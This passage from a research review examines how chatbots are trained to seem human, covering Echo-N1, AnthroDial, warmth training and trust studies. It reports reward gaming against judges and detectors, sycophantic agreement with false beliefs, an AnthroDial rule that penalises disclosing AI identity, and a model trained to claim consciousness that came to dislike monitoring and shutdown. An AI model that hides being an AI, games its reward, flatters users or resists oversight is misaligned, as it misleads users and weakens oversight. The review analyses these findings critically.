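| Questions | Before training | Rewarded for passing as the teacher | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 57.9% | 70.3% | 69.0% |
| School mathematics | 55.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Python programming | 38.8% | 44.3% | 47.0% |
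| Database queries | 47.9% | 59.8% | 59.0% |

These figures are averages of three runs, and most of the differences between the last two columns are no larger than the variation between runs. The gains over the untrained student are reliable, since all 12 runs improved.

The reward works because the teacher is usually right, so correct answers look more like the teacher's. When the student's attempts at a question included both right and wrong answers, the right ones received higher rewards in 71% to 90% of cases, depending on the subject. The teacher's estimates also distinguish between answers that a checker marks the same. This matters because GRPO can learn only from differences within a group, and the checker gave all four answers the same mark in at least 74% of groups. When two programs both failed, the one that passed more of the individual tests received the higher reward in 62%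 of pairs.

The student can still get better at fooling the teacher while its measured accuracy falls. In a single run with GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, GPT-5 Mini went from claiming 85% of the student's mathematics answers as its own to claiming 88%, while the student's measured accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. The student's mathematics may have been no worse, because it had drifted into writing its final answers in a format that the marking program rejects. Nothing in the reward discouraged this change.

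These results don't suggest that training a model to pass for a person would make it more capable. The teacher was 26 to 41 percentage points more accurate than the student, so imitating it meant getting more answers right. A model may instead have to hide what it knows to pass for a person, as Jones and Bergen's games suggested.

### Impersonation

Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a specific person is inherently well suited to impersonation. Someone could use it to fabricate messages from real people or commit fraud on a large scale. Their evaluation makes the risk fairly concrete, because the model had never trained on the users it imitated. In chat, it saw only two to four of each person's earlier conversations, and many people have posted far more than that in public. Zhu and colleagues add that developers could use realistic simulated users to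 train chatbots that prioritize engagement over users' wellbeing or manipulate vulnerable people.

Wang and colleagues used public data or data that people had consented to share, and they recommend watermarking generated text and developing better detectors. A watermark helps only if whoever runs the model leaves it on, and anyone who can query a detector can train a model against it, as the developers of UserLM-2.0 did.

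## Echo-N1 and AnthroDial: companion chatbots and rewards that get gamed

People use companion chatbots for company or emotional support, so their developers have a reason to train for human-likeness. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company NatureSelect did this with reinforcement learning, starting from the open model Qwen3-32B. In everyday chat, a reply earned a reward of 1 if a judge took it for a person's and 0 if not. In emotional conversations, a second judge rewarded replies that showed more empathy than a reference answer.

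### Nonsense that passed for passion

The researchers first used a general language model to judge human-likeness, prompting it to look for disjointed sentences, exaggerated emotion and stock phrases. The reward kept rising during training while the replies became stranger. One reply, translated from Chinese, begins "Secular morality? Secular morality? I don't understand any of that." It then assures the listener at length that they are free, loved and fearless, and ends "you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you".

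Gemini 2.5 Pro classified this text as human, with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its explanation mentioned the repetition and fragments, which the prompt had listed as warning signs, but attributed them to someone overcome by feeling. It treated this "imperfection" as evidence of a human writer, on the grounds that AI text is usually too neat to show such a loss of control. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges had reasoned similarly about ELIZA's rudeness.

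Zhang and colleagues collected these outputs as hard cases, then trained two judges of their own. One saw only the reply, and the other also saw the conversation before it. The table shows how often each judge correctly labelled text as human or machine.

| Judge | Ordinary test set | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
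| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained, sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained, sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

If the ordinary test set contained equal numbers of human and machine lines, the general models did no better than chance. Their low scores on the hard cases are less surprising, because the researchers chose those texts for having fooled a similar judge. That set is also small, since the percentages fit about 32 examples, of which 31.3% would be 10 correct answers and 90.6% would be 29.

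The human examples used to train the judges were tidier than most people's chat messages. They came from pairs of annotators who chatted with each other for four or five days, and editors then corrected their typos and removed their verbal tics. Small typos, however, have the second-largest positive weight in the HL16Q score.

### The better judge on paper

When the researchers trained the chatbot against the judge that was given only the reply, which looked like the best choice in the table, the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding lines that ignored the conversation. The judge could not penalise this because it had no access to the conversation. It would give "nooo. was it the roundabout" the same reward whether the user had just failed a driving test or written "I got the job!"

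To train the other judge, the researchers replaced the last reply in some human conversations with one from a language model. They also swapped the last user messages between pairs of conversations but kept the replies, so that a natural reply might answer the wrong message. The judge therefore had to check whether a reply fitted what came before it. Zhang and colleagues found that only this judge was usable, although it got more than two thirds of the hard cases wrong.

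The researchers don't explain why this judge scored poorly on the hard cases. One possible explanation is that those cases record how a chatbot had fooled a different judge. A judge's weakness does harm only if the chatbot learns to exploit it during training, and a reward for answering the user may have steered this chatbot away from long outbursts about secular morality. The researchers don't report how often the chatbot ignored the conversation under each judge, so the conclusion that this judge was usable rests on their own reading of the results.

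### Why test accuracy doesn't predict behaviour in training

A test measures a judge on a fixed sample of text, but training changes the text the judge has to score. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, good predictions on the original sample don't guarantee good behaviour on the sample the trained model produces. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, including any that score highly by mistake.

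*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a reward that tracks quality on typical text but favours a rare bad reply. For a simpler example using Echo-N1's rewards of 0 and 1, suppose that 98% of a chatbot's replies sound like an assistant's, and the judge correctly gives them 0. The other 2% are emotional outbursts, and the judge wrongly gives them 1. The judge is 98% accurate on this chatbot's replies, but only the outbursts get a 1.

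Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under that penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.2, the share of outbursts becomes

0.02 × e⁵ / (0.98 + 0.02 × e⁵) ≈ 0.75.

The same judge is now 25% accurate, because three quarters of the replies are of the one kind it gets wrong. If λ is 0.1, outbursts make up more than 99% of the replies.

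A judge that always recognised machine text wouldn't work either, because it would give every one of the chatbot's replies 0. Li and colleagues' generator ran into this problem too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a model's replies all receive nearly the same reward, and that a more accurate reward doesn't necessarily train the model better. To be useful, the judge has to misclassify some of the replies as human, and those have to be the better replies.

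Echo-N1 makes a more direct comparison for its empathy reward. The researchers' own judge reasons in writing before choosing between two replies. They fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model that gives each reply a single score, on the same preference data. WorldPM picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs and the researchers' judge in 93%, though their judge got credit only if it chose correctly with the replies in both orders. WorldPM also did better on replies from an unfamiliar model, 78% to 69%.

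WorldPM failed as a reward because the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length within a few training steps. The preferred answers in the training data were usually longer, so WorldPM had learned to favour length. This helps it predict preferences on a test set drawn from the same data, but length works badly as a reward. Training with the researchers' own judge stayed stable. Having WorldPM compare each reply with a reference answer delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and converting its scores to a plain yes or no also delayed it. Turing-RL also tries to limit what a model can gain by exploiting its judge, by capping the reward.

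*R-Align* (2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning on general assistant tasks. On one benchmark, a judge's accuracy correlated only weakly (0.37) with the performance of the model trained on its verdicts. A score that also considered whether the judge's reasoning was sound correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that accuracy could predict little. Still, the result suggests checking why a judge prefers a reply, and Gemini's verdict on the secular-morality text would have failed such a check.

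A judge trained for the task can still be gamed if it stays fixed. In early experiments on UserLM-2.0, Gul and colleagues' simulator learned within 75 steps to get the maximum reward from a fixed, specially trained detector. It wrote much longer messages and took fewer turns, the opposite of what HL16Q would reward. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector throughout training. Zhang and colleagues don't report retraining theirs.

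### What Echo-N1 gained and lost

Besides public benchmarks, the researchers used a private test they call an IQ test. Each question comes after 15 rounds of conversation and checks, for example, whether the chatbot remembers what the user said, keeps track of time or confuses "I" with "you".

| | Private IQ test | Following instructions | Chinese factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 45.5% | 79.0% | 44.0% |
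| After SFT | 29.1% | 81.3% | 42.7% |
| After reinforcement learning (Echo-N1) | 34.5% | 82.6% | 42.6% |

The private scores are consistent with a 55-question test on which the model got 25 answers right, then 16, then 19. With so few questions, the drop after SFT is suggestive but not certain, and the partial recovery could easily be chance. Still, a companion needs these skills, and someone whose chatbot forgets what they said ten minutes ago may not care that it sounds natural. Zhang and colleagues blame the SFT data, in which only 4.45% of the examples were high-quality companion conversations and far more were role-play. They had expected reinforcement learning to repair the damage.

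Whether people find Echo-N1 more human is unknown. The paper's conclusion mentions "high-resolution human evaluation", but every reported rating of the finished model comes from language models. In 30 simulated conversations with people in distress, Echo-N1 met the researchers' standard for success in 14, and the original model met it in none. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the ideal answers used to train the empathy judge and had taken the secular-morality text for a person's writing.

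An LLM judge also compared pairs of answers to the emotional test questions, and its results are hard to reconcile too. Echo-N1 beat the original model in 80% of comparisons and the SFT version in 66%. But the SFT version had lost to the original in 65% of comparisons, so one would expect Echo-N1 to beat it more often than it beat the original. The judge doesn't seem to have been measuring one consistent quality.

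### AnthroDial and the decision to wait

Echo-N1 sends one reply to each user message. Friends who text each other sometimes send two messages in a row, decide against saying something, or don't answer at all. Song, Li and colleagues built these habits into AnthroDial, a system for private chats in Chinese that they released in July 2026 (*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*).

They define anthropomorphic dialogue as text that resembles what a plausible person would write, given a particular character, relationship, situation, history, medium and moment. The definition covers only behaviour, not whether the system has feelings. It is looser than indistinguishability, because nobody has to compare the text with a real person's. It also covers more than the anthropomorphic behaviours AnthroBench counts, since brevity and timing matter as much as claims about oneself.

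In AnthroDial, a model drafts a message, sets a delay before sending it, and decides whether to stay silent. Each speaker can hold only one draft, and the system sends whichever is due first. After every message, both speakers reconsider, and anyone with an unsent draft must keep, change or replace it.

Suppose a learner driver texts a friend "failed my driving test again" at 18:00:00. The friend drafts "nooo" with a five-second delay, and the system sends it at 18:00:05. The friend then drafts "was it the roundabout", due at 18:00:13, while the learner drafts "stalled on the roundabout", due at 18:00:09. The learner's message is sent first and answers the friend's question, so the friend might replace it with "not again". A system that writes one reply per turn cannot represent the friend's unsent question.

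Song and colleagues trained their models on 16,436 of these decisions, so the models learned delays and silences along with wording. Developers more often add the delay afterwards. The system in *Who are you?* waited ten seconds or the time the model took to write, whichever was longer, plus a small random amount. It then displayed the reply at a typing speed of 40 words per minute. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes a system that made users wait 5 to 15 seconds to be connected, because constant availability would suggest a robot.

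Two other projects let the model decide when to speak and compared the result with people. *Time to Talk* (2025) put a language model into group games of Mafia, in which players try to vote out hidden impostors. One call to the model decided whether to speak, and a second wrote the message. Across 21 games, the timing of the model's messages resembled that of the human players. In *Stephanie2* (2026), a chatbot that could decide to wait sent an average of 1.66 messages in a row, compared with 1.70 for people and 2.38 for its predecessor. Its messages were longer than people's, averaging 7.3 words compared with 5.8.

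AnthroDial's own evaluation includes no human conversations for comparison. It also runs on a simulated clock, so the judge reads the times in a transcript instead of waiting through the pauses. Real users may dislike waiting. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users of an ordinary chatbot were 2.2 percentage points less likely to continue after a reply in the slowest tenth than after one in the fastest tenth. Users continued after about 39% of replies overall, so the effect is modest but not trivial. People who want company rather than an answer may be more patient, but even they may not tolerate a realistic two-hour silence.

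### Ten dimensions and a strict pass mark

An LLM judge, Qwen3.5-397B, scores each conversation on a checklist covering ten dimensions. It applies the first five to every message and the other five to the conversation as a whole.

| Dimension | What the checklist looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Casual texting style, no service tone | 13 |
| Concision | Suitable length, no over-explaining | 9 |
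| Persona | Language that fits the character's age, job and habits | 14 |
| Limits | Uncertainty on weak topics, no unlikely expertise | 8 |
| Rhythm | A sensible number and order of messages | 8 |
| Consistency | Remembering facts, not repeating questions | 14 |
| Situation | Fitting the relationship, time and place | 10 |
| Emotional fit | Comfort before advice, suitable intimacy | 11 |
| Initiative | Questions, self-disclosure, new topics | 9 |
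| Development | A conversation that goes somewhere | 4 |

The whole-conversation items address the weakness of Echo-N1's first trained judge, which couldn't tell whether a reply fit the conversation. The item on limits also rewards a habit that helps in Turing tests, where knowing too much can reveal that a speaker is a machine.

Song and colleagues put 16 systems through 100 conversations each. A conversation meets the strict standard only if every checklist item passes for every message and for the conversation as a whole. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best among the systems they hadn't trained, meeting the standard in 32% of its conversations. The model they trained, Qwen3.6-27B, started at 16%, rose to 19% after supervised fine-tuning and reached 39% after reinforcement learning.

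With 100 conversations per system, the seven-point lead over Gemini could be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a deficit of about six points to a lead of about 20. The model's 23-point improvement over its starting point is far too large to be chance.

But the improvement came from reinforcement learning that used the same judge, checklist and pairings of characters and situations as the benchmark, and Gemini had no such training. No human raters took part, so the rise to 39% mainly shows that the model learned to produce replies that the judge, Qwen3.5-397B, rates more highly.

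Reinforcement learning raised the share of individual messages that passed from 76% to 88%, mostly through better concision and rhythm. But the share of whole conversations that passed slipped from 84% to 83%, and passes for initiative fell from 97% to 88%. The patients that HAL trained probably also shifted towards brief replies and fewer questions.

The strict standard may encourage this, because each extra message is another chance to fail. If each message independently has an 88% chance of passing, all messages pass in 53% of five-message conversations but only 28% of ten-message ones.

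Part of the reward is meant to prevent lopsided training by giving weak dimensions more weight. Each dimension's multiplier starts as 1.2 minus the model's estimated ability on that dimension, which is measured from 0 to 1. An ability of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.70, while 0.95 gives 0.25. This makes it harder to raise the reward by overdoing one habit, but all ten scores still come from a single judge, and the weights can't correct that judge's mistakes.

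In September 2026, the same group released a successor, *AnthroDial*, in which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a revised checklist agrees with human rankings. This is an improvement, but agreement on existing systems doesn't guarantee that the checklist will match human judgments of a model trained to maximise its score, for the same reason that 91% accuracy didn't protect Echo-N1 from reward gaming.

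People's judgments can contradict a plausible checklist. For *CompanionSim* (2026), researchers generated 2,240 conversations in which chatbots displayed particular behaviours, then asked people to rate the transcripts. Companion-like behaviours made the chatbots seem less likeable and less human. The raters were reading other people's conversations, and someone attached to a companion may react differently. Still, developers can't assume that more intimacy or self-disclosure will make a chatbot seem more human.

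### Honesty as a fatal failure

AnthroDial first checks for fatal failures, any of which reduces a conversation's score to zero. Most of these rules are sensible, such as those against giving dangerous advice, claiming to see someone who is in another city, or contradicting the character's stated age. But the first failure on the list is "AI identity exposure", which covers any mention of being an AI or a language model.

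The same check selects the conversations the models learn from in SFT and also applies to those sampled in reinforcement learning. If someone asks "are you a bot?" and the model says yes, the whole conversation gets no credit, however natural the rest of it was. An evasive answer would pass, and so would a lie that fitted the character. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) gives "I'm not a human - I'm an AI language model" as an example of clear and honest disclosure, but that answer would fail AnthroDial's check.

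The rule makes sense within the benchmark. Both speakers are models playing fictional people, so nobody is deceived, and a character who announces that it is a language model has failed at the role. But Song and colleagues also describe running the system in chats with real people, who may sincerely ask whether they are talking to an AI. Their check scans for revealing statements and has no exception for that case.

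*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to customer service, scoring replies for "identity neutrality". A reply that avoids words such as "AI" and "machine" gets two points, while one that says "I am an AI assistant" gets none. The stated aim is to keep users from having doubts about where the service comes from.

Other rewards for seeming human probably also discourage models from disclosing that they are AI, though not explicitly. Echo-N1's judge would presumably label "I'm an AI" as machine text and give it 0. Even without such training, models are less forthcoming about being AI when they play a role. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models with no professional role acknowledged being AI in over 99% of responses. The rate was 36% when they had to play a professional, such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, and explain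 their expertise.

Song and colleagues write that a deployed system should disclose that it is an AI and avoid implying that it is human, and that deployment policy should be kept separate from optimising for the benchmark. An app could do part of this with an on-screen notice, but its model would still have learned from conversations in which no character said it was a machine.

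## Warmth training and human-like design: effects on accuracy and trust

People may believe a chatbot more readily if it talks like a friend. That trust is warranted when it matches the chatbot's reliability, so it can become unwarranted if the chatbot gets less accurate, even if users' attitudes don't change. Suppose users accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If its error rate rises from 20% to 27%, they will accept about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 16.

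Most of the evidence on accuracy concerns warmth, which is not the same as human-likeness. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions. A sympathetic fifty-word reply to "failed my driving test again" is warm but doesn't read like a text from a friend, while a curt message can sound human. Cheng and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between scores for the two qualities. Developers of companion chatbots often want both, so a loss of accuracy from warmth training matters to them, but training a model to seem human wouldn't necessarily cause the same loss.

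### Making five models warmer

Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the AnthroBench study, and her colleagues started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. They sampled equally from six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, technical help and refusals, so that the models wouldn't learn warmth for just one kind of task. They then had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to be more empathetic, validating and informal, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts the same.

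The researchers used SFT to train GPT-4o and four open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies. They tested the versions saved after two passes through the data, because warmth scores rose little after that. Human raters also found these versions' replies warmer than those of the original models.

| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
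| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Requests that invite conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any average in the table and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might describe coughing as an interesting response to a heart attack.

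The researchers then added personal remarks to the same questions, such as a sentence about feeling down. In other versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

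Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy. The warm models made about seven more errors per hundred questions than the original models even when the user expressed no belief, so only about four points of the 11-point gap for false beliefs reflect added sycophancy. The gap also widened by four or five points when the user expressed sadness.

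### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the increase in errors. Scores on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were 143 characters shorter on average, and each 100-character reduction was associated with 0.32 points more errors, so length explains only about half a point of the 7.4-point increase.

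In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in error rates ranged from a three-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included only two cold models. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 added GPT-4o and softened "makes" in the title to "can".

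Results from the cold models don't show how training on the ShareGPT conversations would affect accuracy without a change of tone. A direct, concise style could itself improve accuracy on factual questions and so hide some damage from the training. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tested this on three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on ChatGPT's original replies, one on warm rewrites, and one on rewrites with a tone chosen to suit the topic. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged across the three models.

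| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Training on ChatGPT's original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since the models were trained on long conversations but tested on single questions. The age of the data may also have contributed, because ShareGPT dates from 2023 and its answers came from an older chatbot.

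This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for ordinary errors in small models, but it is weaker for large ones. Shi and colleagues tested no large models, and they trained on almost ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, which could have caused more general damage. The only 8-billion-parameter model in the *Nature* study was the one that lost general knowledge, and it had no cold version for comparison. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the original replies would help settle whether the objection applies to large models.

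The objection also does little to weaken the findings on sycophancy. In Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, the models sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time before any training, so the rate had little room to rise. The researchers tested emotional messages, but not on the copies trained on ShareGPT.

Experiments with prompts avoid the problem of distribution shift because they involve no training. Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to be warm and found similar but smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, the same kind of instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. It also halved Llama 8B's score in medical reasoning, but raised its score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt led it to reason. Instructions to be warm can evidently reduce accuracy, but the effect depends on the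 model and the task.

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set that matched their tests more closely. Warm training on this set changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by at most three points in any model. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm models' honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. Models trained with a tone suited to each task did better on MASK in all three cases. The evidence is limited, because the test has only 125 questions and this time there was no copy trained with an unchanged tone, but it is hard to reconcile with the title's claim that empathy is not to blame.

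They also question SocioT Warmth, the score from Cheng and colleagues that Ibrahim's team used to track warmth during training. When people judged which of two replies was more empathetic, the score matched their judgments only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. The score is therefore a poor measure of empathy, but the human ratings in the *Nature* study suggest that the trained models really were warmer.

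### Can a model be warm and still disagree?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the conflict between warmth and honesty from people, who soften hard truths to protect a relationship. Human raters may reinforce this conflict by rewarding kind replies over correct ones. If so, training on better examples might help, such as conversations in which a skilled therapist disagrees warmly.

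There is some evidence that warmth can be separated from at least one kind of compliance. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports training that made four models both warmer and safer. It represents warmth and compliance with harmful requests as two directions in the space of a model's internal activations. If the angle between them is θ, a shift of size *d* towards warmth also moves the model

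*d* × cos θ

towards compliance. At 60 degrees, half of the shift carries over, and at 90 degrees none does. The training lowered cos θ in all four models, by a lot in Llama 8B and only modestly in Mistral and Qwen, where it was already low. However, agreeing with a sad user about the shape of the Earth is not the same as helping with a harmful request, and the models' general knowledge still declined slightly.

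Telling a model to be accurate can make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in 500 conversations. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely failed to acknowledge feelings that deserved it. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but it made seven of the eight significantly more likely to fail to acknowledge those feelings. In a smaller test, even an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect in two of four models.

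The user with the driving test needs both warmth and accuracy. "That's rotten, but you did go through a red light" provides both, and a good friend might well say it.

### Does a more human-like chatbot win more trust?

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested the effect on trust directly. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Although participants knew it was a chatbot, 68% rated it human-like, and 76% said they would prefer an even more human-like one. (Cheng and colleagues found that people choosing between replies slightly preferred the less human-like ones.) Ratings averaged 3.98 on a five-point scale in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and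 South Korea.

The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two features of the chatbot independently:

| Feature | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji; neutral tone; quick, even replies | Human emoji and a name; slang and emojis; varying speed and length |
| Sociability | Factual and task-oriented | Warm and empathetic; social questions; adapts to the user's style |

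This comes close to separating human-like style from warmth. On the five-point scale, the human-like design alone raised the human-likeness rating by 0.20, and sociability alone raised it by 0.18. Together they raised it by 0.39, almost exactly the sum. Each makes a chatbot seem more human, and its effect doesn't seem to depend on the other.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times that number and decided how many points to return. A participant who sent 40 points would finish with 120 if the chatbot returned 60, but with only 60 if it returned nothing.

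Participants sent the most human-like version of the chatbot almost exactly as many points as the least human-like one (*p* = 0.97). The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence didn't change either, but people sent more messages to the human-like version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

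Results varied by country. In Brazil, human-like design raised self-reported trust, engagement and the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the human-like design without the added sociability lowered self-reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the tendency to see it as a friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity. They are right to treat the country results as exploratory, because six countries, three treatments and six outcomes make 108 comparisons, of which about five would look significant by chance. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to detect only fairly large effects.

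The overall null result is solid but narrow. Participants heard that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so the game measured whether they expected it to share. A participant could keep all 100 points and still believe what the chatbot said about vaccines. The treatments were also mild, raising the human-likeness rating by less than half as much as the two extreme versions of Gemini in the AnthroBench experiment. The conversations avoided medical, financial and emotional subjects, where misplaced trust could do the most harm. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots, though they report that the company had no role in designing the study.

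In a different experiment, conversational style did affect how much people believed a chatbot. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes how Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people ask one question of what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Whatever its style, the assistant gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational.

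McVerry does not report how large the effect was, and a single question is a very short interaction. But the two experiments don't conflict, since a human-like manner may make a claim more believable without making people expect generosity from a machine.

Liao and Sundar also tested a small warning icon and a button for verifying the answers. The icon did not reduce trust, but people who clicked the button became more sceptical. Nearly half clicked it when checking was optional. Those people may have been warier to begin with, although in another version of the experiment everyone had to click.

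### Training models to say they feel

A chatbot can also become more human-like in describing itself. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained five small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. They wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", and used 90 for training. Each model answered the questions, its original version scored the answers for human-like self-expression, and GRPO reinforced the higher-scoring ones. They then trained other copies in the opposite direction by reversing the sign of the reward.

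When asked whether it felt anxious that its existence would end, one model trained towards human-likeness said that it did and called awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human". A model trained in the opposite direction said that it was an AI with no self to worry about. But the first kind of model still said that it was an AI when asked whether it was human, so claiming feelings is also separable from claiming to be a person.

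Almost any extra training lowers test scores, so Ishikawa and colleagues compared the two trained versions with each other, not with the original. The comparison shows the effect of the direction of training, but not whether either version was better or worse than the original. The table gives the score of the version that claimed feelings minus the score of its opposite.

| Test | Difference across the five models, percentage points |
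|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | −1.9 to −0.5 |
| Bias questions with too little information to answer | −3.6 to −0.4 |
| Bias questions with enough information | 0.0 to +1.5 |
| Gave an explicit answer, with or without a user's opinion | +0.3 to +2.0 |
| Gave the correct answer in the same test | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Changed its answer when challenged | −0.4 to +2.9 |

The models that claimed feelings were slightly less truthful in every case. Ishikawa and colleagues also conclude that these models resisted sycophancy better, because they gave more correct answers in a test where users often express an opinion. The evidence for this is weak, since the test includes questions where the user gives no opinion or is right, and explicit answers rose more than correct ones in all five models. The models may have answered more often instead of hedging, which would also explain why they did better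 when the information was there and worse when the right response was that nobody could tell.

The trained Gemma and Llama models changed their answers more often when challenged with "Are you sure?", while the three Qwen models showed no clear change. This is another reason not to call the training a cure for sycophancy. No people judged how human the models seemed, and none of the differences was large, so the experiment is best read as evidence that small models can learn to claim feelings without a severe loss of performance.

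*Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, a larger model, acquired preferences that were not in its training data after it was trained to say that it is conscious. As Ishikawa and colleagues summarise them, these included a dislike of having its reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down and a wish for more autonomy, though it remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effects were smaller in two open models. Similar statements from Ishikawa's models would be less surprising, because that team directly rewarded a desire for self-preservation. The GPT-4.1 result suggests that teaching a model to describe itself as a person can affect what it says about human oversight, which a test of factual accuracy would not detect.

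### Practising on a simulated person

Human-likeness is more clearly useful when people use a chatbot to practise talking to others. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support to a language model that played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job or a relative. Each participant had three four-minute conversations, and 91% said afterwards that the troubles seemed quite or very realistic.

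The researchers randomly assigned participants to practise with no feedback, with two short instructional videos, with personal feedback from an AI coach, or with both the videos and the coach. An LLM judge scored how well participants encouraged the other speaker to say more, acknowledged feelings and showed understanding, and took off points for unwanted advice, dismissiveness and talking about themselves. The table shows how many participants improved by more than measurement error would explain.

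| Training | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|
| Practice only | 2.9% |
| Practice and videos | 9.0% |
| Practice and AI coach | 21.6% |
| Practice, videos and AI coach | 26.3% |

Realistic practice alone did very little, and most of the benefit came from feedback. The simulated partner still mattered because it let participants have conversations for the coach to comment on without needing a distressed person for every lesson. In a follow-up, independent human raters also tended to find the higher-scoring conversations more empathic. But Kumar and colleagues measured improvement in further chats with simulated partners, which doesn't show how well people would support a real friend. They also didn't test a less human-like partner for comparison, so the study can't show how much realism is necessary.

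In the SOPHIE experiments, Haut and colleagues reported that practice with a simulated cancer patient improved clinicians' conversations with human actors. In the later spoken version, participants' measured skills were the same with both patients, although one seemed more natural. This suggests that a practice patient may only need to be realistic enough to draw out the skill the clinician is practicing.

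Using chatbots for practice also avoids much of the problem with trust, because a clinician talking to SOPHIE knows that the patient is simulated and doesn't rely on it for medical facts. The simulated patient doesn't have to be warm, either. Real patients can be frightened, curt or hostile, so a simulated one that always thanked the doctor for listening would be less human-like and less useful.

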